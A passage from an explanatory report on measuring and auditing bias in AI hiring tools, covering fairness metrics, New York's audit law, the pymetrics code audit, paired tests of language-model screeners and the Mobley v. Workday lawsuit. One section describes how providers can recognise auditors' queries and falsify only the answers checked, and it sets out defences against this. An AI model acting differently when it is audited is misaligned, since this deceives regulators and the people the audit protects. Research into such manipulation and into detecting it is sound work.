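p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, where the division is impossible and every prediction is correct. The result doesn't depend on what produced the scores, so it also applies to human recruiters.

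### Is approximate equality enough?

Few employers or regulators ask for exactly equal rates. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that the conflict between fairness metrics is much less severe if small differences are acceptable. Suppose 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women are capable, and a tool has a positive predictive value of 81 percent for men and 79 percent for women, with false-negative rates of 21 and 19 percent. Its false-positive rates are then 18.5 percent for men and 14.4 percent for women, so the two groups differ by less than 5 percentage points on all three measures.

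Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of PPV and error rates, in whole percentages, that meet such limits. Across all the base rates they tried, the number rose from 3,640 with exact equality to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations met the limits as long as the base rates were less than about 20 points apart.

They also looked for solutions in real data, assuming that 30 percent of the people selected would be errors. For employment in New York, where the base rates were 49 percent for men and 44 percent for women, they found a solution however many people the system selected. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban students, they found none. But they used the actual outcomes to search for suitable sets of people, and a developer who doesn't know the outcomes may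 be unable to train a model that finds the same people.

A five-point limit can also allow a large disparity. False-positive rates of 1 and 6 percent would meet it, though one group's rate is six times the other's. The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues also has an approximate version, in which a smaller tolerance requires data closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction.

Another reply is that a decision rarely requires every metric. If a school offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing, the serious error is missing one who needs help, so Bell and colleagues would compare false-negative rates. If a label leads to longer criminal sentences, false positives matter more. This approach is sensible, but choosing the metric is a value judgement, and a vendor that chooses after seeing the results can pick whichever metric its product passes.

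A system may also be able to meet different fairness requirements at different stages. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes earlier work by Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed that calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. Chouldechova's identity implies that the PPV of those decisions must still differ between groups if the base rates do.

The base rate p can also depend partly on the rule, since people may respond to it, for example by getting a qualification because it now counts. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that a rule can then achieve both equal error rates and equal PPVs, even between groups with quite different circumstances. The proof shows only that such a rule exists, so an employer would still have to find one that works for its own applicants.

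Changing the base rates only in the data is riskier. A developer can resample past hiring records until older and younger applicants have equal success rates, which removes the mathematical conflict. *Fairness Is Not Enough* summarises a test of this approach by Sariola and colleagues, who used data from an experiment on age discrimination. The resulting models looked unbiased on the usual metrics, but an absolute disparity of 10 percent remained once the researchers corrected for bias in the test labels. In some conditions, the measured discrimination changed direction.

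### Equal at the median, unequal elsewhere

Many hiring tools give applicants a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor has to choose a cut-off. When drafting rules for its audit law, New York City first proposed comparing groups' average scores, then comparing the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that both methods can miss large gaps.

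In one of their examples, two groups have scores that follow bell curves with the same average, 50, but different spreads. Suppose the groups are equally large, and the standard deviation is 8 for group A and 12 for group B.

| Cut-off score | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 89.4% | 79.8% | 0.89 |
| 50 (the median) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 10.6% | 20.2% | 0.52 |
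| 70 | 0.6% | 4.8% | 0.13 |

Both of New York's proposed metrics give a perfect 1.0, because the groups have the same average and the same median. But an employer that interviews only applicants who score above 70 would select people from group B almost eight times as often as people from group A. With a cut-off of 40, group A would be selected more often. The extra check that pymetrics ran at the 70th percentile would have caught this case, but only barely, with a ratio of 0.78.

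Filippi and colleagues then examined scores for 77,460 real candidates from ten models. The recruitment company that supplied the data used a cut-off of 50 out of 100, which was not always the median. They compared results at the two cut-offs in 20 cases covering sex and ethnicity. In three cases, a group fell below the four-fifths threshold at the company's cut-off but not at the median. The difference was trivial in one of these (0.79 against 0.80). In another, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.75 at the company's cut-off and 0.85 at the median. The median also produced one false alarm, with Asian candidates just below 0.8 at the median but at 0.91 at the company's cut-off.

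An auditor who knows the employer's cut-off can simply test at that cut-off. For cases where it isn't known, Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can satisfy every fairness criterion on a finite list and still violate another. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity between the groups, such as the share selected or the share scoring above 70. The result holds even when the groups' base rates are equal.

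The violated criterion in the theorem may be one that nobody has reason to care about, which makes the result less worrying. If men and women list different hobbies, some criterion will reflect the difference even if hobbies never affect a decision. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that, under some assumptions about the data, the largest possible remaining difference shrinks as an auditor adds well-chosen criteria. A longer list of criteria is therefore useful, but meeting them all doesn't prove that a system treats the groups equally.

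### Equal treatment by a tool that can't judge

A tool can also select two groups at the same rate but choose worse candidates from one of them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group is capable. The tool can identify the capable men but not the capable women, so it selects 20 capable men and 20 random women for interview. The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But a capable man has a 40 percent chance of an interview and a capable woman only 20 percent, because about ten of the women's interviews go to women who can't do the job. The employer may then conclude from the interviews that women are weaker candidates.

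A tool may also judge everyone equally badly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* tested for this in 13 versions of eight AI platforms that were free to use in 2025. Each model scored a finance résumé, a human-resources résumé and a fraud-team manager's résumé, all with the names removed, for each of the three jobs. A competent screener should give higher scores when the résumé matches the job.

| Scores for the human-resources job | Human-resources résumé | Fraud résumé | Finance résumé |
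|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 83 | 61 | 24 |
| Grok 3 | 92 | 92 | 89 |

Whether a résumé matched the job explained none of the variation in Grok's scores across all the jobs. Yet Grok had looked almost perfectly neutral in the bias test, where its average scores for the finance and human-resources résumés were the same under Black, Hispanic and White names of either sex as with no name.

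Another test had models score two résumés for a finance director job, both from people in the service industry with no relevant experience. One was full of misplaced financial terms, including a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave this résumé 92 and the plain one 15. A version of Mistral's Le Chat gave them 89.5 and 10. GPT-4o gave both low scores and described the padded résumé as satirical or incoherent.

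The study used only a few invented résumés, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Grok, like the other models, did separate strong, moderate and weak candidates when each applied for the job their résumé was written for. The results therefore don't show that today's screeners are incompetent, but they do show that an incompetent screener can pass a test of names alone. Submitting a few résumés written for other jobs would have been enough to expose the problem.

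### Guessing race and sex

Employers often have no record of applicants' race or sex. A common substitute is to infer race from surname and address, or sex from first name. Wrong guesses put people in the wrong group, which usually makes the groups look more alike.

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 capable men and 40 of 100 capable women. The auditor guesses sex and is wrong about 15 percent of each group, regardless of whom the tool selected. The people labelled as men are then 85 men and 15 women, and their selection rate is

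(85 × 0.6 + 15 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.57

For those labelled as women it is 0.43. A real gap of 20 points has become one of 14.

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, derived a general formula for this distortion. It implies that uneven errors can distort the measured gap less than even ones. If the auditor identified every man correctly but mislabelled 30 percent of the women, the overall error rate would still be 15 percent, but the measured gap would be 15.4 points instead of 14.

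The formula assumes that, among capable people of the same sex, wrong guesses are unrelated to the tool's decisions. That assumption can easily fail. If the tool favours certain occupations and the auditor uses the same occupations to guess sex, the women labelled as men will tend to be the women the tool favours, and the measured gap may be too large. Awasthi and colleagues tried several ways of guessing sex in census data where the true gap was 11.5 points. One that was right 83.8 percent of the time produced an estimate of 20.5 points, while another that was right 82.7 percent of the time produced an estimate of 12.0. An auditor therefore can't choose a method by its accuracy alone.

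*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examines how errors in inferred race affect audits of online advertising. An auditor runs two job ads at the same time for the same audience and checks whether the platform shows them to different racial groups. If the auditor relies on inferred race, the audit can miss a real difference, especially when the difference is small or few people saw the ads. Platforms report only totals, so the auditor can't correct the inferences person by person. Imana and colleagues instead estimated the error rates on people whose race was known and used them to adjust the totals. In simulations, this detected differences that the uncorrected audit missed.

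### Changing the answers for the auditor

A company that recognises an auditor's questions can make its system answer them differently than it would in ordinary use. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams than a broader search would have revealed.

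Faking a fairness audit can take very few changes. If an audit covers 200 men and 200 women, altering one answer moves that group's selection rate by half a point, so two altered answers hide a gap of one point. With only 40 women in the audit, one altered answer moves their rate by 2.5 points. In general, a company that wants to reduce a gap d to a permitted level ε must alter at least

(d − ε) × (size of the smaller group)

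answers.

One defence is to check the system's answers against cases whose correct result the auditor already knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that the auditor has to keep these cases private, because a company that knows them can choose answers that look both fair and accurate. Even with private cases, the auditor can recognise tampering only if it makes the system noticeably less accurate than an untampered one would be.

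They tested this by taking four standard methods for making models fairer and applying them only to the answers the auditor would see. Companies using these methods could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. On an easy task, such as recognising whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling, a large enough audit made concealment impossible. On a harder task, such as predicting employment from census data, some concealment remained possible even when the audit covered 5,000 cases. Models that haven't been manipulated also make many mistakes on harder tasks, which makes a manipulated one more difficult to detect. Hiring is probably closer to the harder task, since nobody has a reliable record of who deserved an interview.

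Godinot and colleagues propose instead hiding the auditor's questions from the company. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases, and the company commits to an answer for each. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a random subset, using a cryptographic method that prevents the company from learning which ones, so the company can't adjust only the answers that will be checked. The auditor also includes some cases whose true answers it has obtained separately, for example by using the service as an ordinary customer, and any mismatch reveals tampering.

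The researchers calculated how well this would work against a company trying to hide half of its gap, with 50 of these known cases.

| Data and attribute | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden questions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit default, sex | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

For COMPAS, the company would have to alter 156 answers instead of 39, in a set twice as large, so the share of altered answers doubles. The method helps little with the hate-speech data, where the smaller group makes up only 8 percent of the cases and the gap is under one point. The company also knows the full set of cases, so it can still falsify answers throughout that set and treat real applicants differently.

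## How are hiring tools audited, and what do the audits leave out?

Auditors of hiring tools can compare the outcomes of real applicants, inspect the vendor's code or submit test applications. With each method, they check attributes fixed in advance by law, by contract or by their own choice.

### The audit New York City requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of its effects, describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers hiring and promotion tools that use machine learning or similar techniques, but only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

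The city's official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets out what the audit involves:

1. The employer or vendor engages an auditor who had no part in building or using the tool and has no financial interest in either company.
2. The auditor obtains the tool's past results for real applicants, along with their sex and race. The auditor may not guess either one.
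3. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group above the median, which can hide gaps at higher cut-offs.
4. The employer publishes the rates and ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.
5. The employer needs a new audit every year.

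Here is how this might look for an invented tool with 1,000 applicants:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 112 | 22.4% | 1.00 |
| Men | 500 | 112 | 22.4% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.87 |
| White applicants | 800 | 184 | 23% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 16 | 16% | 0.67 |
| Black men | 100 | 24 | 24% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 96 | 24% | 1.00 |
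| White men | 400 | 88 | 22% | 0.92 |

The tool meets the four-fifths threshold for sex and for race, but Black women fall well below it. The law requires figures for sex and race combined, so this audit would reveal the problem. It would not oblige the employer to act, because the law sets no minimum ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The law also doesn't require figures for age or disability. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the public consultation, which found that industry lobbying had helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the law.

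Some rules weaken the audit even for race and sex. For example, the auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In a pool of 1,000 people, such a group has at most 19 members, too few for a useful comparison. But the rule depends on a group's share of the pool, not its size, so in a pool of 100,000 the auditor could leave out a group of 1,999.

An employer can also rely on data pooled from several employers, provided it contributed some data itself or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling can hide disparities at individual employers. If one employer selects 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, and another selects 10 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, each has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 1.0. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, and the city has set no standards for that data beyond requiring an explanation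 of where it came from.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

A missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Two employers can use the same software, and the law will cover only the one that gives its score the most weight. Each employer makes that judgement itself, and outsiders can't check it.

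They also point out that employers have a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit with a low ratio could help someone bring such a case. The audits that employers publish may therefore be more favourable than those they keep private.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for about 18 months and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published one. No impact ratio for sex alone fell below 0.8, so checking only sex would not have flagged any tool. But 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8 for a racial group or a combination of race and sex.

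Here a clean result on one attribute did not carry over to another, but part of the difference is probably chance. A full audit covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations of these. Suppose there are 200 applicants in each combination, 2,800 in all, and a perfectly fair tool selects half of them. The highest of the 14 selection rates will typically be about 56 percent and the lowest about 44 percent, a lowest-to-highest ratio of 0.79. The rates for men and women, with 1,400 people each, will typically differ by only 1.5 percentage points.

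The pattern of low ratios also suggests a mix of chance and real disparities. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate below four-fifths of a White group's. In the rest, Gerchick and colleagues saw fewer clear trends as to which groups did better or worse.

Some of the audits contain no information about the tool. Sixteen percent of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in another the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Auditors also disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the comparison group for impact ratios. This was the main reason that 54 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate.

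### Applicants of unknown race or sex

The more common problem is missing information about applicants. In 83 percent of the audits, some people's race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown group was far larger than the known one. The city's ban on guessing race or sex avoids distortion from wrong guesses, but it leaves these people out of the calculations.

Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter. If x people are missing, the most extreme possibilities are that all of them belong to one group and that the tool rejected or selected them all. The group's true selection rate then lies within these limits:

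selected / (applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Suppose another 100 people used the invented tool above without giving their race or sex. The selection rate for Black women could be anywhere from 8 percent (16/200) to 58 percent (116/200). If the comparison rate stays at 24 percent, their impact ratio could range from 0.33 to 2.4.

Gerchick and colleagues applied these limits to the published ratios and found that 70 percent could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing people instead had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, 28 percent of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

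An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of the missing people the tool selected. If it selected 22 of the 100 in the example, the ratio for Black women would lie between 0.37 and 1.30. That rules out the most favourable possibilities but hardly changes the worst case.

Companies made broad claims despite these gaps. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor with a failing result.

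### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. These were possible breaches of the law's requirements, not findings that a tool had discriminated.

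The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied largely on complaints. When state auditors tested the city's 311 telephone line, 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Applicants may also have no reason to complain, because they can't easily tell that a tool assessed them unless the employer says so. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

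WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. But the department's proposed rules concern hidden fees and customer-service chatbots, and the audit requirements appear not to have changed. In August 2026 the department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directed employers to the 2021 law, the existing rule and the guidance. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

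Better enforcement would lead to more complete audits of race and sex, but it would not produce any figures on age or disability unless the city also changed the law.

### Inspecting the code

Outcome audits are less suitable for a vendor like pymetrics, which built a new model for each client, because results for one model may not apply to the next. By inspecting the code, an auditor can check the procedure that produces all of them. Researchers at Northeastern University did this in summer 2020, in what they call a cooperative audit:

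1. They signed a contract with pymetrics that fixed the scope and gave them the right to publish the results.
2. The company gave them its documentation and eight notebooks, files that data scientists use to build models. One was a blank template and seven came from work for clients, including one with its full data.
3. They read the code to see whether it applied the four-fifths rule correctly and whether information about race or sex entered the training.
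4. They tried to trick the system into approving a biased model.
5. They examined the company's safeguards against human error and its treatment of missing data.
6. They watched an employee build and release a model, to confirm that the code they had read was the code in use.

Wilson, Mislove and colleagues reported in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the company passed. The code correctly compared two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups, and used this demographic data only for testing. The researchers also considered how a dishonest client might supply false data, for example by having one employee play the games 50 times under different identities. In their tests, the code either corrected for the false data or failed to produce a model that could pass.

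The human safeguards were less secure, because no technical barrier stopped a data scientist from releasing a model without testing it. The company instead relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which Wilson and colleagues considered reasonable protection.

They also found a possible source of bias in how the company handled missing data. Players in some groups left more games or measurements incomplete than players in others, and the company filled the gaps with the median for all players. To see whether this affected the result, the researchers filled the gaps in other ways and repeated the bias test. The model they examined still met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

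Under the contract, the researchers agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to test combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, or audit the company's yearly tests of models already in use. They also couldn't directly check whether the past players in the test sample resembled real applicants.

The company was interested in examining combinations of race and sex. According to Wilson and colleagues, the parties left these out because regulators did not recognise such groups, and because choosing a less accurate model to meet an unofficial standard might give grounds for a legal dispute. A model could therefore pass every check in the audit and still treat Black women as the invented tool does.

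People often worry that companies will use such audits for publicity or gain influence over the auditors. Here, pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of its employees are co-authors of the academic paper. The researchers also removed the description of the training process from their public report at the company's request.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge the conflict of interest and defend the arrangement. The company paid the university in advance, so the fee couldn't depend on the findings. The researchers published the contract and budget, and kept their tests secret from the company beforehand. They say pymetrics staff contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. They also argue that if only unpaid audits counted as independent, few people could afford to do them, and universities would have to rely on unpaid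 work by graduate students.

These are good answers to the charge that the company bought a favourable result, although an auditor who wants more clients still has a reason to please the company. The audit is good evidence that pymetrics did what it said it did. But pymetrics chose the standard, and the audit doesn't show whether it was testing for the right things.

### Paired tests of language models

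An auditor who can't see the code or the applicants' records can still run a paired test. For a language model that an employer already uses, the auditor would:

1. collect résumés and job advertisements like those the employer handles
2. make paired copies of each résumé
3. submit them with the employer's own instructions, asking for the kind of answer the employer uses
4. repeat each submission, since a model can respond differently to the same text

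Copying the employer's set-up matters because small differences can change the result. Roy and colleagues tested this with 14 job descriptions from India and 210 résumés. For each job they began with a candidate who met every requirement, then removed required qualifications or added desirable ones. Four models assessed the résumés in several ways, including yes-or-no decisions, scores out of 100 and comparisons between candidates.

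Yes-or-no decisions often hid differences in scores. For a software engineering job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0. Removing three required qualifications lowered the score to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. If the model had taken the same 12.5 points off for a woman's name, a paired test of shortlisting decisions would have missed the penalty. The fourteen-model résumé audit used yes-or-no decisions, so it could have missed such differences.

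Scores are more sensitive but harder to interpret. For each model, Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best separated its acceptances from its rejections. These scores ranged from 53 to 73. A five-point gap in scores may therefore affect many applicants or none, depending on the model and the employer's cut-off.

The order of two résumés affects which candidate a model chooses. All four models chose the stronger candidate more often when that candidate's résumé came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger candidate less than half the time. With four résumés, the strongest candidate was most likely to be chosen when their résumé came last.

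The order in which an auditor presents résumés can make a model appear biased against a group when it isn't, or hide a real bias. Suppose a model ignores names but picks the second résumé 70 percent of the time. If the auditor always puts the man's résumé first, the model will pick the woman's in 70 of 100 comparisons and appear to favour women. Running each comparison in both orders fixes this, but the employer's software also has to put applicants in some order. If it lists them alphabetically, a preference for later résumés favours surnames near the end of the alphabet, which may be more common in some ethnic groups. An audit that balances the order would miss this effect on real applicants.

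Ties cause a similar difficulty. Forcing a model to choose between equally good candidates can turn a negligible preference into a large gap, as Chen and Xiao found in their test without names. But allowing ties isn't always more realistic. If the employer has only one interview left to offer, someone has to break the tie, and a slight preference may decide who gets the interview. The auditor should therefore allow ties only where the employer does.

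The wording of the instructions can also affect an audit's result. Karvonen and Marks found that adding details about the employer could produce gaps that simpler instructions had not. An auditor can try several versions, but the employer may edit the instructions after the audit.

Roy and colleagues also used paired tests to look for caste bias, which American audits rarely consider. They compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, historically disadvantaged groups with constitutional protection, with other surnames and found no significant association with scores or shortlisting. Individual scores could still differ sharply. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from a technology résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, which has a surname from the protected category, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, which does not.

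These examples are weak evidence of caste bias, because the researchers chose them after seeing the results and other pairs differed in the opposite direction. They do show that the average difference can be small even when the differences for particular people are large.

### Auditing one decision at a time

A rejected applicant usually wants to know what happened in their own case. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a way to find out, which amounts to a paired test on every real applicant:

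1. Record the applicant's score and the decision.
2. Replace their protected attributes, and any close proxies, with those of the advantaged group. Leave their qualifications alone.
3. Score the altered application with the same system.
4. Subtract the new score from the original one, and flag the case if the decision has changed.

In one example, an applicant scored 28.1 and the system rejected them. Replacing the attributes raised the score to 66.3, enough to advance. A second, simpler model estimated that sex contributed 9.8 points, age 7.2 and race 4.5. These estimates total 21.5 points, little more than half of the actual increase of about 38.

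Barach tested the method on 14,653 people in US census data. The audited system was a model Barach had trained to predict who earned more than $50,000, not a real hiring tool. Replacing the attributes changed 8.0 percent of the decisions. For 0.9 percent of the people, about 130, a rejection became an acceptance.

Barach suggests using the size of the shift to decide which cases a person should review. Reviewing the 5 percent of cases with the largest shifts would find 55 percent of the wrongly rejected people, while choosing the same number of cases by group membership or at random would find about 6 percent. This comparison is less impressive than it looks because the method calculates both decisions for everyone, so an auditor could simply list all 130 people whose rejection became an acceptance.

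Deciding what to replace is harder. When Barach reversed every flagged decision, the impact ratio rose from 0.08 to 0.45 for sex and from 0.39 to 0.58 for race, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gaps to features such as education and working hours, which the method treated as qualifications but also carry information about race and sex. Replacing those too would reduce the gaps further but also erase real differences between applicants. With a résumé, the auditor would also have to rewrite the text without changing anything else.

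### Which attributes each method covers

Outcome audits and code inspections could cover more attributes than they did in New York and at pymetrics, if auditors had the data. The table shows what the law requires, what the pymetrics and Barach audits tested, and what a paired test can cover.

| Attribute | Local Law 144 | pymetrics audit | Paired test | Barach's single-decision audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
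| Sex | Required | Tested | If the auditor varies names or pronouns | Tested |
| Race | Required | Tested | If the auditor varies names or other signals | Tested |
| Race and sex combined | Required, except for groups under 2% | Excluded by contract | If the auditor varies both | Replaced together, but no separate results for combinations |
| Age | Not required | Not tested | If the auditor varies dates | Tested |
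| Disability | Not required | Not tested | If the auditor adds a disclosure | Not tested |
| Dialect, hobbies and other indirect signals | Only through their effect on race and sex results | Not relevant to the games | If the auditor varies them | Only if the auditor replaces them |
| Attributes nobody listed | Only through their effect on race and sex results | Only through their effect on race and sex results | Not tested | Not tested |

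## Does a clean audit settle a legal claim about another attribute?

Under US law, a good audit result on race or sex is no defence to a claim about age or disability. Federal law covers these attributes in separate statutes with different tests.

Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and an employer has to justify a tool's unequal effect as a business necessity. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, but the employer has the lighter burden of showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids unjustified selection criteria that screen out even one person because of a disability. An employer could therefore have an impact ratio of 1.0 for disabled applicants as a group and still lose a claim brought by one of them.

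Judging each attribute separately can also hurt the people who sue, as it did the Black women who sued General Motors.

### A fair total after an unfair step

The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A Connecticut agency required employees to pass a written test to be considered for permanent promotion to supervisor, then chose from those who had passed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ White rate |
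|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | – |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

An audit of promotions alone would have shown a higher rate for Black candidates than for White ones. Four Black employees who had failed the test sued, and the state replied that its "bottom line" was fair. The Court ruled against the state, five to four. Justice Brennan's majority opinion held that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black candidates did not make up for excluding someone with a discriminatory test.

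Justice Powell argued in dissent that this confused two kinds of claim. Disparate impact claims compare groups, so he thought a court should look at how the group fared in the end. He also warned that employers might respond by dropping tests or hiring by quota.

*Teal* concerned only one attribute, at two stages. But if promoting other Black candidates can't make up for excluding a Black candidate, it is hard to see how treating women fairly could make up for excluding an older man.

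The ruling also affects where an employer should audit. A résumé score, an online test and an interview are separate steps, and each can lead to a claim. It may be impossible to tell which of hundreds of features in a single learned model caused the harm. Since 1991, Title VII has let courts treat a process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis, so a plaintiff may not have to identify the feature.

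### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main American test of these rules for AI hiring tools is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, filed it in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

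No court has yet found that Workday's software is biased. The rulings so far concern which claims can proceed and what evidence the two sides must share. Workday denies the allegations. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes a company statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Workday also says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers control the process.

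The first important ruling was the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they state a plausible claim. Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims on race, age and disability go ahead. She dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

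In his disability claim, Mobley alleged that Workday's tools drew on pymetrics and on personality tests, and that people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse on such assessments. The Northeastern University audit of pymetrics covered only sex and race, so even a perfect result would not address that claim.

Workday says its tools are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics", according to Fortune (2025). That alone doesn't rule out bias through proxies. Mobley's résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and Lin found it plausible that software could infer both his race and his age from that entry. The college experiment by Karvonen and Marks supports the idea that models can infer race from a college, but the models they tested favoured Morehouse graduates.

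### Can the vendor be liable?

Workday argued that discrimination law didn't apply to it because it only sells software. But all three federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin reasoned that an employer that lets a vendor's tool reject applicants has handed over part of its traditional role, which makes the vendor its agent. Under that reasoning, it doesn't matter whether a person or a program rejects the applicants.

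Under the order, a company that makes a spreadsheet isn't liable if an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers using it don't know it does this. Without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

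Lin rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency. Such agencies find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

The ruling rests on what Mobley alleged, so whether Workday acts as an agent is still in dispute. If courts accept the agency theory, a vendor would have reason to test for every attribute the law covers, even those its customers don't ask about.

### How strong is the evidence?

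Lin considered more than 100 rejections across many industries enough to suggest a common cause. That was a reasonable basis for letting the case continue, but it is weak proof of bias. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024: more than 356 million applications through Workday's software and more than 27 million job offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance and the outcomes were independent, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be

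(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,700. With a 3 percent chance per application, which is realistic for competitive jobs, it would be about 5 percent. People with long runs of rejections are also more likely to sue. To show a disparate impact, the plaintiffs will need selection rates for whole groups.

### From one applicant to thousands

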